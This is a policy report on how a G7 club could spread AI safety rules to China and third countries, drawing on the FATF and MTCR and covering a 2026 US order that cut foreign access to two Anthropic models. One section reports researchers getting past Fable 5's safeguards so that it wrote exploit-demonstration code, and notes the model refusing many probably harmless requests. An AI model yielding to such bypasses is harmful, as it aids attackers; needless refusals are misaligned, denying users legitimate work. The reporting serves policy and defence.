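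But China has good reason to distrust a device that its rivals designed alone, because the device could contain a hidden means of spying on its data centres or shutting them down. Beijing already has this worry about ordinary chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A proven record in Canada or Japan wouldn't settle this suspicion, because the makers could alter the version sent to China.

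Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open design, take apart random samples and perhaps develop the devices together. A government that knows exactly how a sensor works may find it easier to deceive. But secrecy would probably be worse for devices that China would have to install, because China could refuse them.

The club should therefore start work now but not finish it without China. Members could publish their designs, give Chinese engineers samples to examine, and wait to set a final standard until they have heard the objections. Satellite analysis and intelligence methods can stay secret because they don't depend on Chinese trust. The obvious place to raise the subject is the exchange on testing that American officials expect to hold with China, although the other six members are not part of it.

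An AI version of the 1988 experiment could be quite small. Each country would train a harmless model in one of its own data centres and declare how much computing it had used. Engineers from the other country would bring their own instruments and try to verify the declaration. Neither government would have to accept a limit on its AI first, and if the instruments failed, both would find out before relying on them in an agreement.

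## Whether China and third countries would adopt the club's standards

Members would have less to verify if Chinese developers followed the club's standards for their own reasons. Companies already obey other kinds of foreign rules to reach customers abroad, and governments copy rules that solve a problem they share. Third countries also matter because many have yet to write any AI rules and could borrow from the G7, from China or from neither.

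### How a rule spreads

A government can make compliance a condition of selling in its market, as Italy has tried to do with DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator blocked the company's chatbot in January 2025, and its competition authority later got DeepSeek to commit to warning users more clearly that answers could be false. Such conditions therefore affect Chinese developers who want European customers, but they have much less effect on open-weight models. The chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. The European Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

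Blacklisting a company, which means naming it as an offender so that others stop dealing with it, can punish the company without giving it any reason to adopt a standard. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Z.ai went on to release some of the strongest open-weight models. The United States had listed it for helping China's military modernisation, so passing a safety test would not have got it off the list.

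Technical standards bodies reach Chinese developers more easily because Chinese engineers help write the standards. China also uses these bodies to spread its own methods. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN telecommunications summit in July, a Chinese government institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models.

Governments also imitate each other. In 2019 China and the other G20 members endorsed AI principles drawn from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Imitation requires nothing from the club, but China can leave out whatever it finds inconvenient.

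Finally, an exporter can build its rules into the technology it sells. The State Department plans to fund a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs service. If the pilot succeeds, shippers in other countries could end up following American record-keeping rules because the software requires them. The club can't impose its rules on Chinese developers through chips it refuses to sell them. China can also use this method, and it works well in countries that buy Chinese equipment and build on Chinese models.

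### The anti-money-laundering club that China joined

The G7 has twice started a club that later had to deal with China. G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their 1989 Paris summit to fight money laundering. The FATF wrote 40 recommendations for national laws, and its members inspect each other's compliance.

In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began to publish the names of places that didn't cooperate. The first list had 15 entries, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. Russia passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. The FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst cases.

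The FATF can't fine anyone. Its lists work because banks treat a listed country as risky and ask its customers more questions, or avoid them altogether. Researchers have measured the effects in several ways:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Morse (2019), *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* | Listed and unlisted countries | Listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF standards |
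| Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 89 developing and emerging economies, 2000–2017 | Grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* | Payments between banks | Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent as many as before |

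The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and a country with weak banks might have lost investment anyway. Laws are also easier to change than behaviour. In 2022 the FATF reported that countries' laws met 76% of its standards on average, up from 36% in 2012, but that many countries still did badly at stopping dirty money.

Unlike Russia, China was never on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) blacklist. It became an observer in 2005, passed its first dedicated anti-money-laundering law in 2006 and joined in June 2007, although inspectors had found gaps in its rules. China had its own reason to join, which was to get other countries' help in finding money that corrupt officials were moving abroad. It held the FATF presidency from 2019 to 2020. FATF's lists are good evidence that a club can press small and medium-sized economies to change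 their laws, but they are little evidence of whether it could press China.

### The missile club that never admitted China

In 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and to control sales of parts. The regime now has 35 members. Like the G7, it has no treaty and admits new members only by consensus.

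China was selling missiles that the regime was meant to stop. Washington alternated between penalties and rewards to change this:

1. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of satellites and fast computers to China over missile sales to Pakistan. China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and Washington lifted the restrictions in 1992.
2. In 1993 Washington concluded that China had sent Pakistan parts for M-11 missiles, and imposed sanctions again. It lifted them after China agreed in 1994 not to export surface-to-surface missiles above the MTCR limit.
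3. In 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return the United States waived penalties and agreed to resume work on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets.
4. In 2002 China published its own export controls, with a list of restricted items close to the MTCR's.
5. In 2004 China applied to join. The members didn't reach consensus, partly because the United States doubted that Beijing enforced its controls.

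China's exports of complete long-range missiles became rare, but Chinese companies kept supplying parts and materials. The United States has sanctioned Chinese suppliers to missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan many times since 2002, including in 2023 and 2024. China also profited from the members' restraint by selling smaller armed drones to Middle Eastern governments that Washington had turned down partly because of the MTCR. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the rules so that American companies could compete.

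The club therefore changed Chinese law and some Chinese conduct without admitting China. This took 15 years, and much of the pressure came from the United States alone.

### Which of the two an AI club would resemble

| | FATF | MTCR | AI club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts pressure on outsiders | Banks and investors | Mainly the US government | Governments, and perhaps cloud companies and app stores |
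| What compliance costs Beijing | Little | Sales, and influence over buyers | Little for incident reports; a lot for limits on training |
| How members spot a breach | Inspections by other members | Intelligence on shipments | Tests of released models, and some intelligence |
| How an outsider improves its position | By completing a published plan | By persuading every member | Undecided |

China probably responded differently to the FATF's and the MTCR's rules mostly because of what each required it to give up. It already wanted to catch money launderers, as the FATF required, but it also wanted to sell missiles, which the MTCR restricted. China also has reason to stop criminals from using AI to attack its banks, so rules on reporting attacks and securing models could spread as the FATF's did. A rule against publishing the weights of capable models is closer to the MTCR's, because China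 would lose one of its main ways of winning foreign users.

The FATF's threat to cut countries off from dollars and euros was also stronger than an AI club's threat would be, because those currencies have no comparable substitute. A company cut off from American models can download a Chinese one that is several months behind.

China's record on missile exports suggests that it might copy an AI club's rules but enforce them unevenly. For instance, Beijing could require outside testing of every large model and quietly exempt a lab that works for the army. Club members might see the new law and become less vigilant. The exemption could also be harder to detect than a missile sale, because satellites and intelligence agencies could track a missile part to Pakistan, while an exempted model might never leave its data centre.

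### Who follows the Hiroshima framework

The G7's reporting framework for AI companies puts no pressure on outsiders. Its first version had 39 questions on subjects such as testing, security and governance. An organisation could answer them only if it was based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that had adopted the OECD's AI principles (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). China belonged to none of these groups, so DeepSeek could not have filed a report.

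By 30 November the OECD, which collects the reports, listed 35 filed during 2026:

| Home country | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 10 |
| Japan | 8 |
| United States | 7 |
| Canada | 4 |
| South Korea | 2 |
| Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania | 1 each |
| China, Italy, United Kingdom | 0 |

Only five reports came from outside the G7. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed, as did a South Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had not filed again, including Amazon and SoftBank.

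The OECD revised the framework in May 2026, on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. The new version is simpler for small companies, has separate questions for model developers and ordinary users of AI, and covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. G7 leaders also left the framework out of their Évian texts, so a government deciding whether to follow the G7's standards could reasonably ask how much the G7 still cares about them.

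The reports contain little information about safety. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, and many didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The OECD doesn't check the answers. A Chinese company that filed such a report would show little more than its willingness to take part.

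Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could favour companies with good reports when they buy AI or award funding. Companies now report for publicity, and this would give them market access as a further reason. That incentive could draw in Chinese developers if the OECD let them file reports, though many G7 governments are unlikely to buy Chinese AI however good the report is.

The framework may also have limited appeal for poorer countries. Guey and colleagues gave the Hiroshima process 0 out of 2 for its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN's dialogue both got 2.

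### Who signed Pax Silica

The United States has its own, much more active club, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The newcomers included India and the Netherlands, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the EU had also signed.

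Among G7 members, Germany also signed on to Pax Silica in June, and Italy followed in July (Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Italy joins the Pax Silica*, 2026). France is covered only through the EU. Canada took part in early meetings but hasn't signed. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the absence of Canada and Mexico hard to explain.

Pax Silica attracts third countries because it offers them investment and a place in the supply chain, but it includes no commitment to test models. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a related statement on AI, committing to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory could still require safety tests, and three of them, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, later signed Macron's Paris Call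 as well. But a finance ministry that dislikes regulation can now cite its country's commitment to the United States.

The San Francisco Declaration of November goes further on security. The ten Pax Silica participants that signed it agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and they plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration defines sensitive technologies partly by the advantage "hostile actors" would gain from them (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so several third countries have accepted the principle of keeping technology from a rival. However, fewer than half of Pax Silica's participants signed, and Germany and Italy did not.

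Like South Africa, Kazakhstan hasn't chosen a side. It signed both Pax Silica and the agreement founding China's AI organisation, so it could get both American chips and Chinese training courses.

### What China requires of its own developers

China already regulates some AI more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register any chatbot able to influence public opinion before offering it to the public. In the United States, showing a model to the government before release is voluntary.

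A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to test generative AI services. The tester needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. Many of these risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar in Europe. But the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes criticism that the Communist Party doesn't allow. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square could help a chatbot pass, but the testers would learn little about whether it can break into a hospital's network.

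China required labels on AI-generated content before the EU did. Since September 2025, its companies have had to add visible labels and embed hidden ones in the file's metadata. The EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The two sets of rules have similar aims, and a company could use much of the same software to comply with both. Neither China nor the EU needed the other's permission or a joint institution to adopt its rules.

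Chinese officials have also begun to write about the dangers that worry G7 governments. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee helped to publish in September 2025, covers loss of human control, the use of AI to help make biological and chemical weapons, and the misuse of open-weight models. The framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring of AI risks but sets no limit on model capabilities.

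| Subject | China | Similar rule elsewhere | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Compulsory | EU AI Act | Close |
| Tests before a public launch | Compulsory for many chatbots | Voluntary access for the US government | Similar timing, different aims |
| Loss of control and weapons | Government guidance | EU AI Act and its code of practice | Similar concerns, but only the EU has binding duties |
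| Political speech | Compulsory censorship | None in the G7 | Far apart |

### What Chinese companies publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. The promises resemble those that Western companies and the Chinese company Zhipu made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

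By Anthropic's count, most leading Chinese labs had released no safety test results as of 2025. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after it released the weights. That was too late to inform the decision to release the model, though the evaluation can still help other researchers.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It defines "yellow lines" that should trigger stronger safeguards and "red lines" that a model must not cross, in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits. The framework is similar to how Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their own policies, which shows that Chinese researchers can adopt the approach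 without joining a Western club. But the laboratory can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba use the framework.

Some developers in G7 countries also have weak practices. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, graded eight developers in December 2025. Meta and xAI received grades in the D range, as did DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. If the club's standard is based on what companies in its member countries do, some of those companies don't meet it either.

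### Where people use Chinese models

Chinese models have spread quickly, partly because many are free to download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and a company can serve millions of people from a single copy.

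Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, and estimated that its use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and could observe its use only indirectly. Several of the highest figures come from countries where American companies don't offer their services, so those figures don't show that users preferred DeepSeek to ChatGPT.

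Singapore chose a Chinese model even though it had American alternatives. In November 2025 its national AI programme built a new version of Sea-Lion, a model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google. Singapore is also a founding member of Pax Silica, the American club for chips, which shows that a government can join that club and still build on a Chinese model.

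### Whose rules come with the model

Suppose a company in Nairobi downloads Qwen and uses it to build an assistant for hospitals. The model will reflect some Chinese rules, because Alibaba trained it to avoid certain subjects. The company may also test the assistant with Chinese tools, because they are free and designed for Qwen. If its engineers then attend a course in Shanghai and advise the Kenyan health ministry, the ministry's first guidelines could resemble China's.

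A Chinese open-weight model used in a third country is at least as likely to be covered by nobody's rules as by China's. China's 2023 regulations cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't protect patients in Nairobi who use a medical assistant built on an Alibaba model. The company that builds the assistant can train away the model's safeguards without Alibaba knowing. If Kenya has no law on medical AI, the assistant might go into use without any safety test. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, so the club's problem comes partly from open weights and only partly from Chinese influence.

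If the company instead rented the model from Alibaba's cloud service, Alibaba could update the safeguards, suspend the account and insist on its own terms, as OpenAI can with its customers. Beijing could also pressure Alibaba. Chinese standards therefore probably spread further through rented services, equipment and training than through downloads.

The G7 may therefore gain more from persuading third countries to adopt safety rules than from persuading them to avoid Chinese models. A Kenyan rule that hospitals must test any AI before using it would cover Qwen, ChatGPT and any later model. But Kenya would need people who can run the tests, and the Hiroshima framework doesn't provide them.

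### Technical standards without a political agreement

Some people hope that engineers can agree on standards even if their governments agree on nothing else. The best test is the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and an American organisation provides its secretariat. Each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a draft, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone.

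The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation to make someone responsible for its AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Independent auditors can certify companies that comply, and Anthropic and Microsoft have certificates. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024. An auditor can therefore check a company in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco against the same requirements, although China and the United States have no agreement on AI safety.

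World trade rules also favor adoption. Members of the World Trade Organization, including China, are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, with exceptions for purposes such as national security.

But ISO/IEC 42001 sets management procedures and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A developer could follow them all and still release a model that helps people make a biological weapon. The EU didn't find the standard sufficient for its AI Act, and European bodies are writing a separate one that focuses more on harm to the public. If allies can't agree that the standard is enough, China's adoption of it is only modest progress.

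Politics can also affect the technical committees. In 2003 China announced that it would require all wireless devices sold there to use its own security standard, WAPI, whose details it shared with only a few Chinese companies. It suspended the plan in 2004 after American objections, and in 2006 ISO members chose a rival standard developed mainly by Western companies. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair. A standard for frontier AI could cause a worse dispute, because a test for dangerous abilities might reveal how to build a weapon, and the pass mark could determine whose models reached the market.

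Governments are still willing to endorse AI standards in general terms. G20 technology ministers met in North Carolina in September, with China present and the United States as host, and adopted a consensus statement with AI standards as one of its six subjects. The announcement described no means of enforcement, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

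Countries can develop common technical standards without a political agreement when the standards cover vocabulary, record-keeping and management. They are much less likely to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, because that decision would restrict some countries' companies more than others. International standards also take around three years to write, and a frontier model can be out of date in less than one. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be a useful next step. Engineers could draft much of it, it wouldn't oblige anyone to stop building AI, and the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September still lacks such a definition.

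## What exclusion from frontier models does to security and safety

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all non-Americans from two frontier models, and it lifted the order 18 days later. The order treated Canadians and Chinese citizens alike, but it probably affected Canadians more, because the leading American developers already refused to serve customers in China. The order is therefore better evidence about excluding allies than about excluding rivals, but it also shows how hard it is to withhold a model from some people and not others.

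### The order of 12 June

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic lets chosen organisations search important software for flaws so that they can repair them. The programme began in April with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, as Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026).

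A US government letter told Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, but gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An American official later confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

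The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Under US export law, letting a foreigner in California use controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Checking customers' passports would not have identified every foreign user, because many companies build models into their own software. A Canadian contractor could have been using Fable 5 through an American company's sales tool without knowing it.

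Those who lost access included American customers, the Glasswing partners and anyone abroad who had started to use Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU and Anthropic had agreed only days before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use Mythos 5. European banks lost less because none of them had received Mythos.

### How dangerous was the flaw in Fable 5?

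The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that all eight models Anthropic listed could reproduce the demonstration. If this is right, foreign attackers could get from a Chinese model anything that the order kept from them.

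Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Even so, the government's initial caution was reasonable. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, a large technology company had just found a flaw in its safeguards, and nobody could be sure within a day how serious the flaw was.

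Restricting access by nationality was a strange way to limit the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same trick. The government may have chosen it because export law gave it clear power over foreigners' access. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), had expressly not authorised any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

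### Trusted partners, at Évian and afterwards

The G7 leaders met in Évian three days after the ban. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reported that delegates at the opening dinner asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners". They argued that better models would help allies defend themselves against rivals such as China, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed.

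Washington then restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes these partners as about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to give foreigners in the United States access to them, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

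Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing partners abroad. Foreign defenders still couldn't use the model that would have helped them most, even though the legal ban had ended.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, describes this as the Commerce Department strong-arming a private company. The terms don't specify what kind of finding would lead to another ban, so a foreign hospital deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 can't judge how likely one is.

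Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

In the following months, "trusted partner" came to mean an early user the US government had helped choose. Trump's order of 2 June had invited developers to select these users with officials. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating which companies got the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The administration finished its voluntary framework for early access in August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By September, American companies were keen to join the trusted-partner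 programme, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found they were unsure how it worked.

Allies had even less information. The White House asked in September that new models be kept from Britain's AI Security Institute. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports an American official saying the White House wanted to secure US systems first. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

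The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the US administration's October reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. NDTV Profit reported that Britain's AI minister partly credited a summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. A country without a famous testing institute or a monarch to help would have found it harder to get the same result, because there were no published conditions for it to meet.

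### Cameron Kerry's warning from 2013

In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) argued that the ban had undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world. Kerry, now at the Brookings Institution, was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks a ban on foreign nationals similarly "brands allies as adversaries" and pushes them to treat the United States as an adversary too.

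The Obama administration responded to the anger by declassifying information and adding safeguards for foreigners. Distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry wants Washington to work with allies, including on the newest models, through the G7 and the international network of safety institutes. He also wants Congress to pass AI laws that make American models easier to trust.

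His comparison is persuasive about politics but less so about trade. After 2013 Europeans talked a lot about leaving American cloud companies, yet those companies still dominate the European market. Kerry also counts 46 governments funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Many must have started before June, so the ban can't have caused them all, but it did give their supporters a much better argument. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) made a related complaint, that American control had become too volatile for anyone to build safety rules around it.

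### Three kinds of access

People who argue about "access to Mythos" can mean any of three things.

| Kind of access | What the user gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Help with coding, research and office work, with hacking requests mostly blocked | Distillation, or attacks by someone who finds a serious way around the safeguards |
| Cyber defence | A way to find flaws in the user's own software and show which ones matter | The user searches somebody else's software |
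| Testing by a government institute | Evidence of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, sometimes before release | The institute's government uses what it learns for attacks, or loses it to spies |

Ordinary use of a frontier model does little for security. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 refuse many requests that were probably harmless, because a question about a flaw can come from a defender or an attacker. A European bank that regained Fable 5 in July could have used it to write reports but not to search its payment system thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

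Defensive access helps a bank directly, but it also creates the greatest danger if the developer trusts the wrong user. Access for testing requires far fewer accounts and can end after a few weeks. Testing doesn't repair any bank's software, but a government can use the results to judge whether its banks need to hurry.

A government can therefore allow one kind of access and refuse another. It could let a Chinese university use a safeguarded model while keeping Mythos 5 from the Chinese army, provided the safeguards worked and the university didn't share its account.

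Access can also create a security risk for the user. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. If a foreign ministry used a similar service to check its computers for weaknesses, an American company would hold a record of them. Some governments might refuse defensive access for that reason.

### The argument for withholding a model

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often have to show that an attacker could exploit it. Attackers do the same work except for the repair, so their requests to a model can look identical to those of defenders. The model's developer therefore has to rely on knowing who is asking.

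That is particularly difficult with Chinese users. Since September 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A Chinese company could use Mythos 5 honestly to protect its customers and still have to tell the government about flaws that foreigners hadn't yet fixed. Chinese intelligence agencies might then exploit those flaws. The armed forces might also use the model if the company was one of their suppliers.

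Timing also matters, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired security hole, while a defender has to close all the important ones. On this view, the American request for a first look at new models makes sense even when the next user is a friendly government. Spies occasionally work inside allied governments, and each extra user is another possible source of leaks.

The argument for withholding a model is strongest when the model can do something that available alternatives can't. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the argument was weak in the case of Amazon's bypass. It would be much stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Withholding it also works only until outsiders have something similar, which has recently taken months.

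### Two flaws and who repairs them

Access to frontier models for defense can also benefit people who don't have it. Much of the world's software uses the same free components, and anyone can install a patch for a component once its maintainers publish it.

In late 2021 a member of Alibaba's cloud security team reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records events inside other software. The American foundation that maintains Log4j published a patch, and companies everywhere installed it. A researcher in China had helped protect American banks without any agreement between the two governments. But Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company because it had not told them about the flaw promptly.

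Suppose now that an American Glasswing partner uses a new model to find a similar flaw. Chinese companies can install the patch even though they have never used the model. But if the flaw is in scheduling software that only Chinese ports use, no Glasswing partner has a reason to look for it.

The dates below are illustrative. They assume that defenders need two months to find and fix a flaw and two more to install the patch, and that an open-weight model catches up after six months.

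| Month | Flaw in shared software | Flaw in Chinese port software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Members get the model and start looking | Nobody who defends the ports has the model |
| 2 | The maintainers publish a patch | No change |
| 4 | Most users have installed it, including those in China | No change |
| 6 | Attackers get a comparable model and find few targets | Attackers and Chinese defenders get the model and start looking together |
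| 8 | No change | The Chinese company publishes a patch |
| 10 | No change | Most ports have installed it |

The shared software is mostly safe two months before ordinary criminals can search it with an equally good model, but the ports are exposed for up to four months. During the first six months, only people outside China can examine the port software with such a model, and some of them work for American intelligence agencies. China's lack of access could also harm G7 countries, even though a US official might regard it as an advantage. An attack that stopped the cranes in Shanghai, the world's busiest container port, would delay goods for factories and shops in G7 countries. Criminals could also take over badly protected Chinese computers and use them to attack machines elsewhere.

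China could solve much of this problem itself. If a Chinese developer gave its new model to Chinese software companies four months before publishing the weights, those companies could finish their repairs first. The club would benefit too, which is a reason to explain openly how Glasswing's early access works, even while excluding Chinese companies from it.

The shared patch has limits too, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anyone who delays installing a patch may therefore be in more danger after its publication. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about and kept secret. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch two months later, when attackers used the flaw in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England and payments at petrol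 stations in China.

### Fewer testers, and warnings that nobody can check

Britain's institute and other testers together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but within days of the release Amazon's researchers still found something the safeguards should have blocked. This is a good reason to want more testers from different places, who will try different things. But the terms of the ban kept British government testers, who already knew the model well, away from it while Anthropic worked on better safeguards.

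The German Marshall Fund reports that over 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter against the restrictions within a week. The Fund says cooperation between American and European security teams survived because they had worked together for years. A longer ban would have tested that cooperation more.

Outsiders may also stop believing claims they can't check. In June even Anthropic, which had the model and had seen a demonstration, disputed the government's view of the danger. A foreign government had neither the model nor a demonstration. If Washington used its new incident channel to warn Beijing that a model could break into Chinese banks, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the danger was real or the Americans wanted to frighten them into slowing China's developers. They might waste days they needed for repairs.

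### A reason to buy elsewhere

Exclusion also makes substitutes more attractive. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a customer who loses access can switch to one of them. Once a company has rebuilt its software around a Chinese model, it may not switch back when the ban ends.

Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company, announced on 2 December that it would get early access to new models from China's Z.ai and adapt them for European data centres. It promises to measure the models' security and political bias before deployment. The announcement is marketing and doesn't mention the June ban, but it appeals to organisations that want control over the AI they run and offers them a form of frontier access that the US government can't cut off.

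The ban probably added little to China's motive to build its own AI, because chip controls had already pushed it to do so. The ban changed more in countries such as France and Canada, where many officials had been content to rent American models.

### China, an ally and a poor country

| Who is excluded | What exclusion can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | Use by a rival's military and intelligence agencies; easier copying | Unpatched Chinese systems; distrust of American warnings |
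| A close ally | Leaks, and a few months in which the ally knows about American weaknesses | Weaker shared defences; fewer good testers; customers who look elsewhere |
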